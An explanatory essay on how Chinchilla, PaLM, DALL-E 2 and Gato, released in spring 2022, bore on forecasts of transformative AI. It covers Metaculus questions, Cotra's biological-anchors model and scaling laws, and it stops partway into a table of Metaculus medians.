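# How the large AI models of spring 2022 shortened forecasts of transformative AI

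## How the arrival of advanced AI was being forecast before spring 2022

Between late March and mid-May 2022, DeepMind, Google and OpenAI announced four AI systems. Chinchilla and PaLM produce text, DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions, and Gato is a single network that plays video games, captions images and moves a robot arm. Over the same weeks, users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their expected date for a "weakly general" AI about a decade earlier. Several researchers later published shorter forecasts too.

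Whether those revisions were reasonable depends partly on the earlier forecasts and partly on which of two similarly named events people were forecasting. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quantified this as economic growth ten times as fast as today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work people can do, though forecasters use different tests for it. Either could arrive without the other. A collection of specialised programs might speed up growth tenfold without any one of them being general, and a general program might exist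 for years without speeding up growth because it was too expensive or too awkward to use widely.

### Timelines and medians

A timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date at which TAI or AGI arrives. People usually quote only one point of it, the median date, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Here is an invented timeline for someone forecasting at the start of 2022:

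| Period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030–2039 | 20% | 30% |
| 2040–2049 | 20% | 50% |
| 2050–2099 | 35% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The right-hand column reaches 50% at the end of 2049, so that is this forecaster's median. She doesn't expect AGI to arrive at that particular time, and she gives it a 10% chance of arriving within eight years.

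A forecaster's median can stay the same even when she comes to expect advanced AI sooner. Suppose she gives it a 30% chance of arriving before 2040, a 20% chance of arriving in the 2040s, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never, which puts her median at the end of 2049. If she moves ten percentage points from "later or never" to the 2030s, her chance of arrival by the end of 2049 rises to 60%, and her median falls to about the end of 2044 if she spreads the 2040s probability evenly. If she instead moves the ten points from the 2040s to the 2030s, her chance of arrival before 2040 rises by the same amount, to 40%, but her median stays at the end of 2049.

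### The two Metaculus questions

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast. On a question about when something will happen, users enter a probability distribution over dates, built from up to five bell-shaped curves. According to Metaculus's current description, the site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and displays the 25th and 75th percentiles beside it. The community prediction is meant to respond to large changes of opinion but not to every outlier. It can also move without anyone changing their mind, if new users join with different views.

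Metaculus asks forecasters for probabilities and scores them once the outcome is known, under a rule meant to reward honest forecasts. Forecasters don't stake money as they would on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares and the price is read as a probability. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they are motivated by leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in some tournaments, and the wish to be right. The same page cites a good record on elections and on the early months of COVID-19. That record is weaker evidence for questions about AGI, because forecasters who misjudge its arrival may have to wait decades to find out, much longer than they wait for an election result.

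Two questions matter here. Metaculus question 3479, the weak-AI question, opened on 18 January 2020, and its present title is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by Anthony (2020). The original title was bolder, as the older copy of the page shows: Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The tests under that title were modest, though. A typical college-educated person was supposed to find all of them easy, and the author described them as "arguably" a somewhat lower bar than parity between human and machine. One system must do all of the following:

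- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine, at the level that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the vase would not go in the box because it was too tall", a reader has to know enough about vases and boxes to see what "it" is.
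- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test (a score of 600 in 2016), working from images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

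The system must also be "unified". It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing a game. A set of separate programs, one for each test, does not count. A network like Gato is relevant to the question only because of this requirement. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve the question. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on the outcome.

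Question 5121, the full-AGI question, is much harder, and its tests need only be within the reach of "at least some humans". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists four conditions, again for a single unified system:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which the judges deliberately try to unmask the machine.
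- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.
- Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with a single answer to each.

The question's wording has changed. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* omits the 75% minimum for each subject and keeps only the 90% average.

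Neither list includes an economic condition. A system could meet all eight conditions while economic growth continued at its usual rate, so a Metaculus date is not a forecast of TAI, and a large shift in one need not imply a large shift in the other. This is especially true of the weak-AI question, where an early date may reflect little more than optimism about AI's performance on school mathematics and an old video game.

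Expert opinion was no more settled. The background text of the weak-AI question cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

By 2020 researchers had found at least one thing about AI progress that they could predict fairly well. A modern language model is a neural network with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training it guesses the next word (or fragment of a word) in a huge body of text, and a procedure adjusts the parameters to make each wrong guess less likely. The total arithmetic this takes is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the model's error from its size, its training data and its training compute. In the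 simplest form

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and researchers estimate the constants a and b from models they have already trained. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then lowers the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase lowers what remains by another 11%.

So improvement is steady but increasingly expensive. Because it is steady, forecasters can train a few small, cheap models, fit a line to their errors, and estimate the error of a model a thousand times more expensive before anyone builds it. But the formula only predicts errors in guessing text. Forecasters have to use their judgement to estimate when a model will be able to do useful things like long division or writing a working program.

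GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, made many people take more seriously the idea that computing power (compute) was the main driver of AI progress. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and its training took about 10^23 floating-point operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2 even though its design was largely the same, so a still larger model would presumably be better again. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives two further reasons for the emphasis on compute. Several successful techniques had been known for decades before researchers had enough compute to make them work. Compute had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown 44-fold since 2012.

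Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, thought that GPT-3 wrote rather like a person who spends at most a second thinking about each word. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of Cotra's method, he used estimates that put GPT-3 at a bit smaller than a mouse brain, and models 100 to 1,000 times larger within range of a human brain. Others held that making models larger would never produce real understanding. Karnofsky replied that they had never defined real understanding well enough to predict which tasks would stay hard.

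### Biological anchors

In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had already estimated the brain's computing power, worked out when a machine of that power would cost a thousand or ten thousand dollars, and expected AGI at about that time, usually between 2010 and 2030. In the interview with Filan, Cotra objected that they had left out most of the cost, because they counted the computer needed to run a mind but not the search for the program. Her method of biological anchors was an attempt to estimate the cost of that search. She worked on it from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020).

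The first step is to estimate how much computation the brain does. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put it at the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. The estimate is based on synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, each of which fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. Processes inside the cells add little, because there are a thousand times fewer cells than synapses. Critics objected that the brain is so mysterious that it must do more computation somewhere. Carlsmith examined the possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible, though the estimate remains uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

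Cotra then asked how large a model would have to be to transform the economy. It could be somewhat less capable than a person, which reduces the required size by perhaps a factor of ten. But engineers tend to do worse than evolution (she compared cameras with eyes), which increases it by a factor of about a hundred. She settled on a model ten times the size of the brain.

The next step is to estimate the compute needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020, which is extremely uncertain. Cotra used six anchors and gave each a weight. Epoch AI reports the medians and weights below.

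| Anchor | Training compute equals | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
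| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | what all nervous systems did since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three "horizon" anchors, which use a scaling law to estimate how many data points are needed to train a network with a given number of parameters. For a language model, a data point is one word, guessed rightly or wrongly. For a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, it may be a ten-minute match, since only the result shows whether the program played well. For the hardest human work, such as running a research project, it could be months of work. Cotra called the time needed to judge performance the effective horizon length, and training compute grows roughly in proportion to it. She regarded it as the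 largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. If long tasks can be broken down into short ones, as an essay can be broken down into sentences, the lower compute estimates in the table may be enough.

Karnofsky estimated that, in the most expensive case, a training run would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. To forecast how soon a training run would become affordable, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would climb rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

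Together, these rates make the affordable amount of training grow about two and a half times a year, or tenfold roughly every two and a half years. A tenfold change in the required compute therefore moves the forecast date by two or three years. At that pace, closing the gap of nine orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the short-horizon anchor would take about 23 years.

Finally, the method converts these estimates into a probability for each year. The probability of TAI by 2040, for example, is the share of the weighted distribution of training requirements that lies at or below the amount of training the richest project could afford in that year. The results were about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, where she moved her median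 earlier, Cotra (2022) recalled that the 2020 model had also given about a 15% chance by 2036, and that these figures had been close to her overall view at the time.

Cotra called the weights on her six anchors the most subjective part of her 2020 forecast, and most of her critics attacked them. Weighting the anchors equally gave a similar median, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years changed a good deal with the weights. She had also marked down the cheapest routes to TAI, reasoning that if a transformative model cost only a million dollars, somebody would already have built it.

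The assumption about algorithms rested on less evidence. Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research" on it. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to two or three years because progress on a broad, ill-defined task seemed likely to be slower. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the forecast's error to this input. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, but later measurements, which were not available to her in 2020, put them at about 200%. Readers could still see from her admission that this was the input where new evidence about training efficiency could change the forecast most.

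## What Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato showed

At the end of March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers of large language models had been wasting much of their compute. The team trained a model called Chinchilla to test the claim. PaLM and DALL-E 2 followed in April and Gato in May, though none was mainly about efficiency.

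### Chinchilla

Suppose a laboratory can afford a fixed amount of compute. It can train a very large model on a modest amount of text, or a smaller model on more text. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the training compute is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a laboratory that doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens.

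In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that many laboratories then followed. Under that law, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. So models grew while the amount of text hardly changed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but their developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

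Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, thought that Kaplan's method had biased the answer. During training, developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each wrong guess changes the parameters. Kaplan reduced it on the same schedule in every run. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the error is greater than it would be in a run planned to end at that point. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many below 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

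To get a better answer, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance in three ways. One was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and find, for each amount of compute, which run had the lowest error. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes within each. The error fell and then rose again as the models got bigger, so every budget had a visible best size. They also fitted a formula to all the runs together:

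error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The N term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the D term is the error added by training on too little text. When compute is fixed, reducing one term increases the other, and the best model is the one that minimizes their sum.

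The three estimates were close. The best number of parameters grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. With an exponent of 0.5, a laboratory with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The 0.46 estimate is the least secure because it comes from the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues gave it a range of only 0.454 to 0.455, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on partly reconstructed data, disputes their confidence intervals. The other two estimates don't depend on the formula.

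These methods put the best model size at 40 to 70 billion parameters for the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text, which gave it 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one for Gopher. The results on MMLU, the 57-subject test that also appears in the full-AGI question, were as follows.

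| | Average score on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Average human rater | 34.5% |
| GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 67.6% |
| Human experts | 89.8% |

Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, according to the abstract of "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models". A panel of 73 forecasters had on average expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, and it beat the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG on nearly every test for which the paper gives both scores.

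Chinchilla averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 researchers put together BIG-bench's 204 tasks, which range from linguistics to software development, because they thought the tasks were beyond language models. The gains were much smaller on some tests of common sense, and on one of them, PIQA, both models scored 81.8%.

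Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios) and on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. These eight tasks are only weak evidence that extra training text adds more knowledge than reasoning, and Chinchilla improved on many other tasks that require reasoning.

The comparison has some weaknesses. A model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had the test questions in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged this and put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought it was less of a concern. They had also changed the training algorithm, the way of splitting text into tokens and the mixture of sources, so the two models differed in slightly more than the balance of size and text. And they could afford only one new training run at this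 scale, and had none between it and the small models. None of this seems large enough to explain a gain of 7.6 points from a model a quarter of the size. If anything, the bend in the trend suggested to them that 70 billion parameters might still be too many.

Besides scoring better, Chinchilla was much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. Later developers pursued this saving further than Hoffmann and colleagues had. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but a company that expects heavy use may do better to train a small model on far more text and save money on every answer.

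Very large models, however, now looked more expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute before it was worth building. A forecaster who bases timelines on compute could read Chinchilla as bringing TAI nearer, because the same money bought a better model, or as pushing it back, because a brain-sized model needed more training.

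### PaLM

Google announced its Pathways Language Model (PaLM) on 4 April. According to Narang and Chowdhery's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022), the model had 540 billion parameters and Google trained it on 6,144 specialised chips, more than the company had used for any earlier model. Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022) put the training text at 780 billion tokens. By the formula above, training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, four times as much as Chinchilla.

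PaLM was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had called such models oversized a few days earlier, and they estimated that a model of about PaLM's size should be trained on some 11 trillion tokens. PaLM's scores were therefore probably lower than Google could have achieved with the same compute. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay from mid-2022, predicted that PaLM would remain the largest model that uses all its parameters on every token.

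Narang and Chowdhery described PaLM's underlying design as a "well-studied, well-established recipe". Only the scale was new, and the main question was whether the recipe would keep working. They tested PaLM mostly by "few-shot" prompting, which puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model for the task. PaLM beat the few-shot scores of earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 standard English-language tests.

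Given five examples in each prompt, PaLM scored higher on average across 58 BIG-bench tasks than the average person who had tried them. Its average score also rose by roughly the same number of points each time the model's size was multiplied by a given factor. Narang and Chowdhery took this to mean that the benefits of scale had not yet levelled off.

The average person is a modest standard, though, and an average over 58 tasks can hide many failures. Other researchers later put together BIG-Bench Hard, 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human score. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that PaLM did not beat it either when asked for a direct answer. Models were even further from experts. On a scale for the whole of BIG-bench, mentioned in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, experts should score close to 100, and the best language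 models in 2022 averaged less than 20.

#### Abrupt improvements

Although average performance improved smoothly with scale, performance on some tasks jumped. Small models did no better than chance on these tasks, while a larger one did much better. Researchers call such abilities "emergent". They matter to forecasters because a scaling law fitted to small models would not predict them.

Evidence from PaLM suggests that size alone did not cause the jumps, so a forecaster could not count on finding one size at which each happens. Google had also trained a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 14 BIG-bench tasks on which this version had made the jump and GPT-3 had not, although GPT-3 has nearly three times as many parameters and was trained with more compute. They include logic grid puzzles and reading comprehension from an American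 graduate admission test. The paper also lists many tasks on which no model beat chance or size made no clear difference, and five on which larger models did worse.

In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), researchers gave PaLM a little further training that included filling gaps in a text as well as continuing it. On some tasks, such as identifying odd metaphors, the original PaLM had improved sharply only at 540 billion parameters, but with the extra training the improvement began at 62 billion. On the "navigate" task, the largest model's score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how developers train the model, and a model may need only a small change in training to do a task that looks out of reach.

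Part of the abruptness may also come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves about 0.6% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about 35%. A gradual improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sudden jump in the test score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, still has a section on whether emergent abilities really exist. This made little practical difference to a forecaster in April 2022, because either way it was hard to predict from small models which tasks the next large one could do.

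#### Reasoning and jokes

PaLM did best on multi-step problems when its prompt included examples of worked reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. For example, a prompt might include a question about how many rolls a baker has left after making six trays of twelve and selling fifty. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, while a chain-of-thought prompt would also show the working (6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 50 = 22). The model then writes out its own working before it answers a new question.

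With eight such examples and a calculator, PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of thousands of school mathematics questions. Without the calculator, it solved 54%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that its developers had trained on 7,500 of these problems and given a calculator and a separate program to check its answers. PaLM's gain was small, but it needed only eight examples and no checking program. Children aged 9 to 12, for whom the questions are meant, solve about 60%. Narang and Chowdhery added that earlier models such as Gopher had benefited less from scale on problems of this kind.

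Many people remembered that PaLM could explain jokes. Given two examples of a joke with an explanation, it explained new jokes that were not on the web, including one about a whale. A good explanation requires some knowledge of the world and an understanding of why two meanings clash, which is hard to attribute to copying. But Narang and Chowdhery chose the examples they published and gave no success rate, so readers of the announcement couldn't tell how often the explanations failed.

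PaLM did about as well at programming as Codex, an OpenAI model specialised for the task, after training on a fiftieth as much Python code. A version with further training on Python repaired 82.1% of a set of broken programs so that they would compile, compared with the previous best of 71.7%. Narang and Chowdhery's announcement doesn't list any tasks that PaLM failed at, so its limits were harder for a reader in April 2022 to judge than Chinchilla's.

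### DALL-E 2

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built DALL-E 2 at OpenAI around an existing kind of network called CLIP, which turns both pictures and captions into lists of numbers, or embeddings. Its developers train CLIP on pictures with their captions (about 650 million images in this case) so that a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings. The embedding of a photograph of a corgi is then close to that of the words "a photo of a corgi". DALL-E 2 roughly reverses the process:

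1. CLIP turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A network called the prior uses the caption and its embedding to produce an image embedding, a rough specification of a picture that would fit the caption.
3. A second network, the decoder, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that matches the specification remains. The picture is only 64 pixels wide and 64 high.
4. Two more networks enlarge the picture to 256 × 256 and then to 1024 × 1024 pixels, filling in detail.

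In symbols, if y is the caption, z the image embedding and x the picture, the method splits one hard problem into two easier ones:

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

The prior gives P(z | y), the probability of each specification given the caption, and the decoder gives P(x | z, y), the probability of each picture given the specification and the caption. The system can produce varied pictures for the same caption because many specifications fit one caption and many pictures fit one specification. These networks were all small compared with PaLM. The decoder had 3.5 billion parameters and the prior about one billion.

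How big an advance DALL-E 2 was depends on which earlier system it is compared with. OpenAI's public announcement, *DALL·E 2*, compares it with the first DALL-E, from January 2021. Evaluators preferred the new system for realism 88.8% of the time and for its match to the caption 71.7% of the time. But OpenAI had published another system, GLIDE, between the two, and Ramesh and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures from GLIDE and DALL-E 2 and asked which they preferred.

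| Question put to the raters | DALL-E 2 preferred to GLIDE |
|---|---|
| Which picture looks more like a photograph? | 48.9% (± 3.1) |
| Which picture matches the caption better? | 45.3% (± 3.0) |
| Which set of 16 pictures is more varied? | 70.5% (± 2.8) |

DALL-E 2 and GLIDE were level on realism within the margin of error, and GLIDE was slightly better at matching the caption. DALL-E 2's clear advantage was variety. Both systems have a setting that makes pictures more realistic but less varied. When Ramesh and colleagues turned it up, GLIDE's pictures for a caption converged on the same camera angle, colours and sizes, while DALL-E 2's stayed varied because the prior had already fixed the content of each one. DALL-E 2 also had the best score on a standard automatic measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones (10.39, where lower is better, against 12.24 for GLIDE and about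 28 for the first DALL-E).

Most of the improvement in realism that people noticed in April 2022 had already happened in GLIDE, so forecasters who had followed the field closely had less reason to be surprised. The pictures at the front of the paper, such as a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, added to the surprise because they were selected from a separate production version, which OpenAI had trained for longer on more images. At first only a limited number of trusted users could try that version, but OpenAI opened it more widely in July.

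Ramesh and colleagues reported several failures in DALL-E 2. When asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it often mixed up the cubes' colours, and did so more than GLIDE. They suspected that a CLIP embedding records the objects and colours in a picture but not which colour belongs to which object. When asked for a sign that says "deep learning", the system drew signs with garbled letters, perhaps because the embedding doesn't record spelling precisely and the system receives words as fragments rather than letter by letter. Busy scenes such as Times Square lacked detail, which they attributed to the small picture that the decoder starts from.

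If these explanations are right, the failures came from particular design choices and don't show that image generators in general can't connect a colour with an object. Google's Imagen, which appeared soon afterwards, had a simpler design and used a very large language model to interpret the caption, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes. Still, in April 2022 DALL-E 2 could produce a convincing oil painting but could not reliably arrange two coloured blocks, so the quality of its pictures was a poor guide to how well it understood a sentence.

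### Gato

DeepMind announced the last of the four, Gato, in May. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained the kind of network that predicts text to predict actions as well. It used the same parameters for every task, including simple conversation. Earlier researchers had often used one design for many games, but usually trained a separate network for each.

Such a network handles only tokens, so Reed and colleagues had to turn everything into them. They split text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 and gave each piece a number from 0 to 31,999. A button press on a game controller became a number from 0 to 1,023. They rounded continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, to one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. They cut pictures into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, each of which took up one place in the sequence.

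To use Gato on a task, the researchers first gave it part of a successful demonstration to indicate what the task was. Gato then received its first observation, such as the current screen of a game, and predicted the tokens of an action one at a time. The game carried out the action, the next screen was added to the sequence, and the process repeated.

Gato learned to act almost entirely by imitation. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues recorded specialist programs that had learned by trial and error, and kept mainly the episodes in which the programs did well. Gato learned to predict what the specialist would do next. It didn't practise any task itself, so it could learn a game this way only after someone had built a program that played it well.

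Gato was also small, with 1.2 billion parameters, less than 1/400 as many as PaLM, because a larger network would have been too slow to control the robot. Its training took about four days and used roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of Chinchilla's compute. This estimate is based on a training run of a million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

#### The 604 tasks

Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks: 596 control tasks, such as games and robot simulations, and eight sets of text or captioned images. They scored each control task on a scale where 0% matched random actions and 100% matched the specialist that Gato had imitated. They reported that Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters. The share is about the same if only the 596 control tasks are counted.

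How good half a specialist's score is depends on the specialist. Gato matched or beat the average person in 23 Atari games. Montezuma's Revenge, the game in Metaculus's weak-AI question, was not one of them. On the hardest of a set of tasks that require following written instructions in a simple grid world, Gato scored 75%, while two earlier programs trained only on that task scored 77% and 90%. On the robot's block-stacking test, with shapes Gato had not seen before, it did about as well as an earlier program built for stacking. In conversation its answers were usually relevant but, as Reed and colleagues put it, "often superficial or factually incorrect".

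Gato's generality seems to have made it worse at individual tasks. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average person in 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. They thought a larger Gato might close the gap. They had some evidence that size helped, since average performance rose as the model grew from 79 million parameters to 364 million and then to the full 1.2 billion, but they tested only three sizes.

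#### Did skills transfer?

Gato's ability to perform 604 tasks would suggest that adding more tasks leads towards a general intelligence only if learning one task helped it with others. It might instead have stored something like 604 separate skills. To find out, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data, then gave a 364-million-parameter version a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared networks that had previously trained on all the remaining data, on tasks from the same family only, on text and images only, or on nothing.

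| New task | Earlier training on everything | Earlier training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | No better than training on the same family | Helpful |
| The Atari game Boxing | No benefit | No benefit |

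Gato benefited from training on data outside the task's own family in two of the four cases. Text and images helped only with the apple task, perhaps because its scenes look somewhat like photographs. In Boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than the others, and Reed and colleagues suggested that the game looks too different from the rest of the data for anything to carry over.

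Gato's result with the real robot was more impressive. All of its earlier block-stacking data involved putting a red block on a blue one. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. This is real transfer and would be useful to a robotics company, but it is only transfer from one block-stacking task to another.

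Unlike GPT-3 and PaLM, Gato also could not learn a new task from its prompt. It could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, and one picture could use more than a hundred of them, so sometimes only a few moments of a demonstration fit. In early tests on unfamiliar tasks, a demonstration in the prompt gave no significant improvement over no prompt at all. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, an outside review from October 2022, concluded that Gato did "not fully benefit" from sharing one network between tasks.

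Gato may have been too small. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* argued that a network with many tasks to learn must first memorise the particulars of each, and starts to learn general methods only when it has capacity to spare. On that view, weak transfer at 1.2 billion parameters is little evidence of what would happen at 100 billion. But the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any negative result in a small model, and the experiment that could have settled the question never took place. According to a note added later to the essay, Google's leaders responded to ChatGPT's success by moving DeepMind's effort to language models, and the Gato research stopped.

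### The four results side by side

On 18 April, before Gato's release, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 did not seem to be bigger steps than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, though he added that he was no expert. The measurements give his view some support on DALL-E 2, which matched GLIDE on realism, but less on Chinchilla, which changed what developers thought they could achieve with a given amount of compute.

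These results are all from 2022, and later systems have surpassed them. For example, GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that outperforms other generalist agents on many tests of robotics, games and computer use. The table includes only what a forecaster could have known at the time.

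| System | Date | What the developers measured | What a forecaster could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | Error of over 400 small models; scores of one large model against Gopher at similar compute | Developers had been using compute inefficiently, and better models were available at no extra training cost |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Few-shot scores on language, reasoning and programming tests | Returns to scale had not levelled off on average, but jumps on single tasks were hard to predict |
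| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Human preferences between pictures; an automatic measure of realism | Image generation had improved quickly since January 2021, much of it before DALL-E 2; understanding of captions lagged behind |
| Gato | May 2022 | Scores relative to specialist programs; learning on four new tasks | One small network could hold hundreds of skills, with little evidence that they helped one another |

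## How the Metaculus dates moved, and who moved them

At the start of April 2022, the median on Metaculus's weak-AI question was about 2042. By 21 April it was January 2032, and by mid-June it was January 2029. The dated figures below come from people who recorded the median at the time or looked it up later, and from later copies of the question pages.

### The weak-AI question

On 12 April, Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a short post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, that the median had fallen six years to 2036. Commenters added older readings. Six days later, Scott Alexander reported a median of 2033 in Astral Codex Ten and called the change the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. One of his readers, a blogger who doesn't worry about rogue AI, began checking the date and noted it at intervals until December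 in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). Hadshar later looked back at the same question in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, as did The Decoder in a 2023 news article, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| Date of reading | Median, weak-AI question | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
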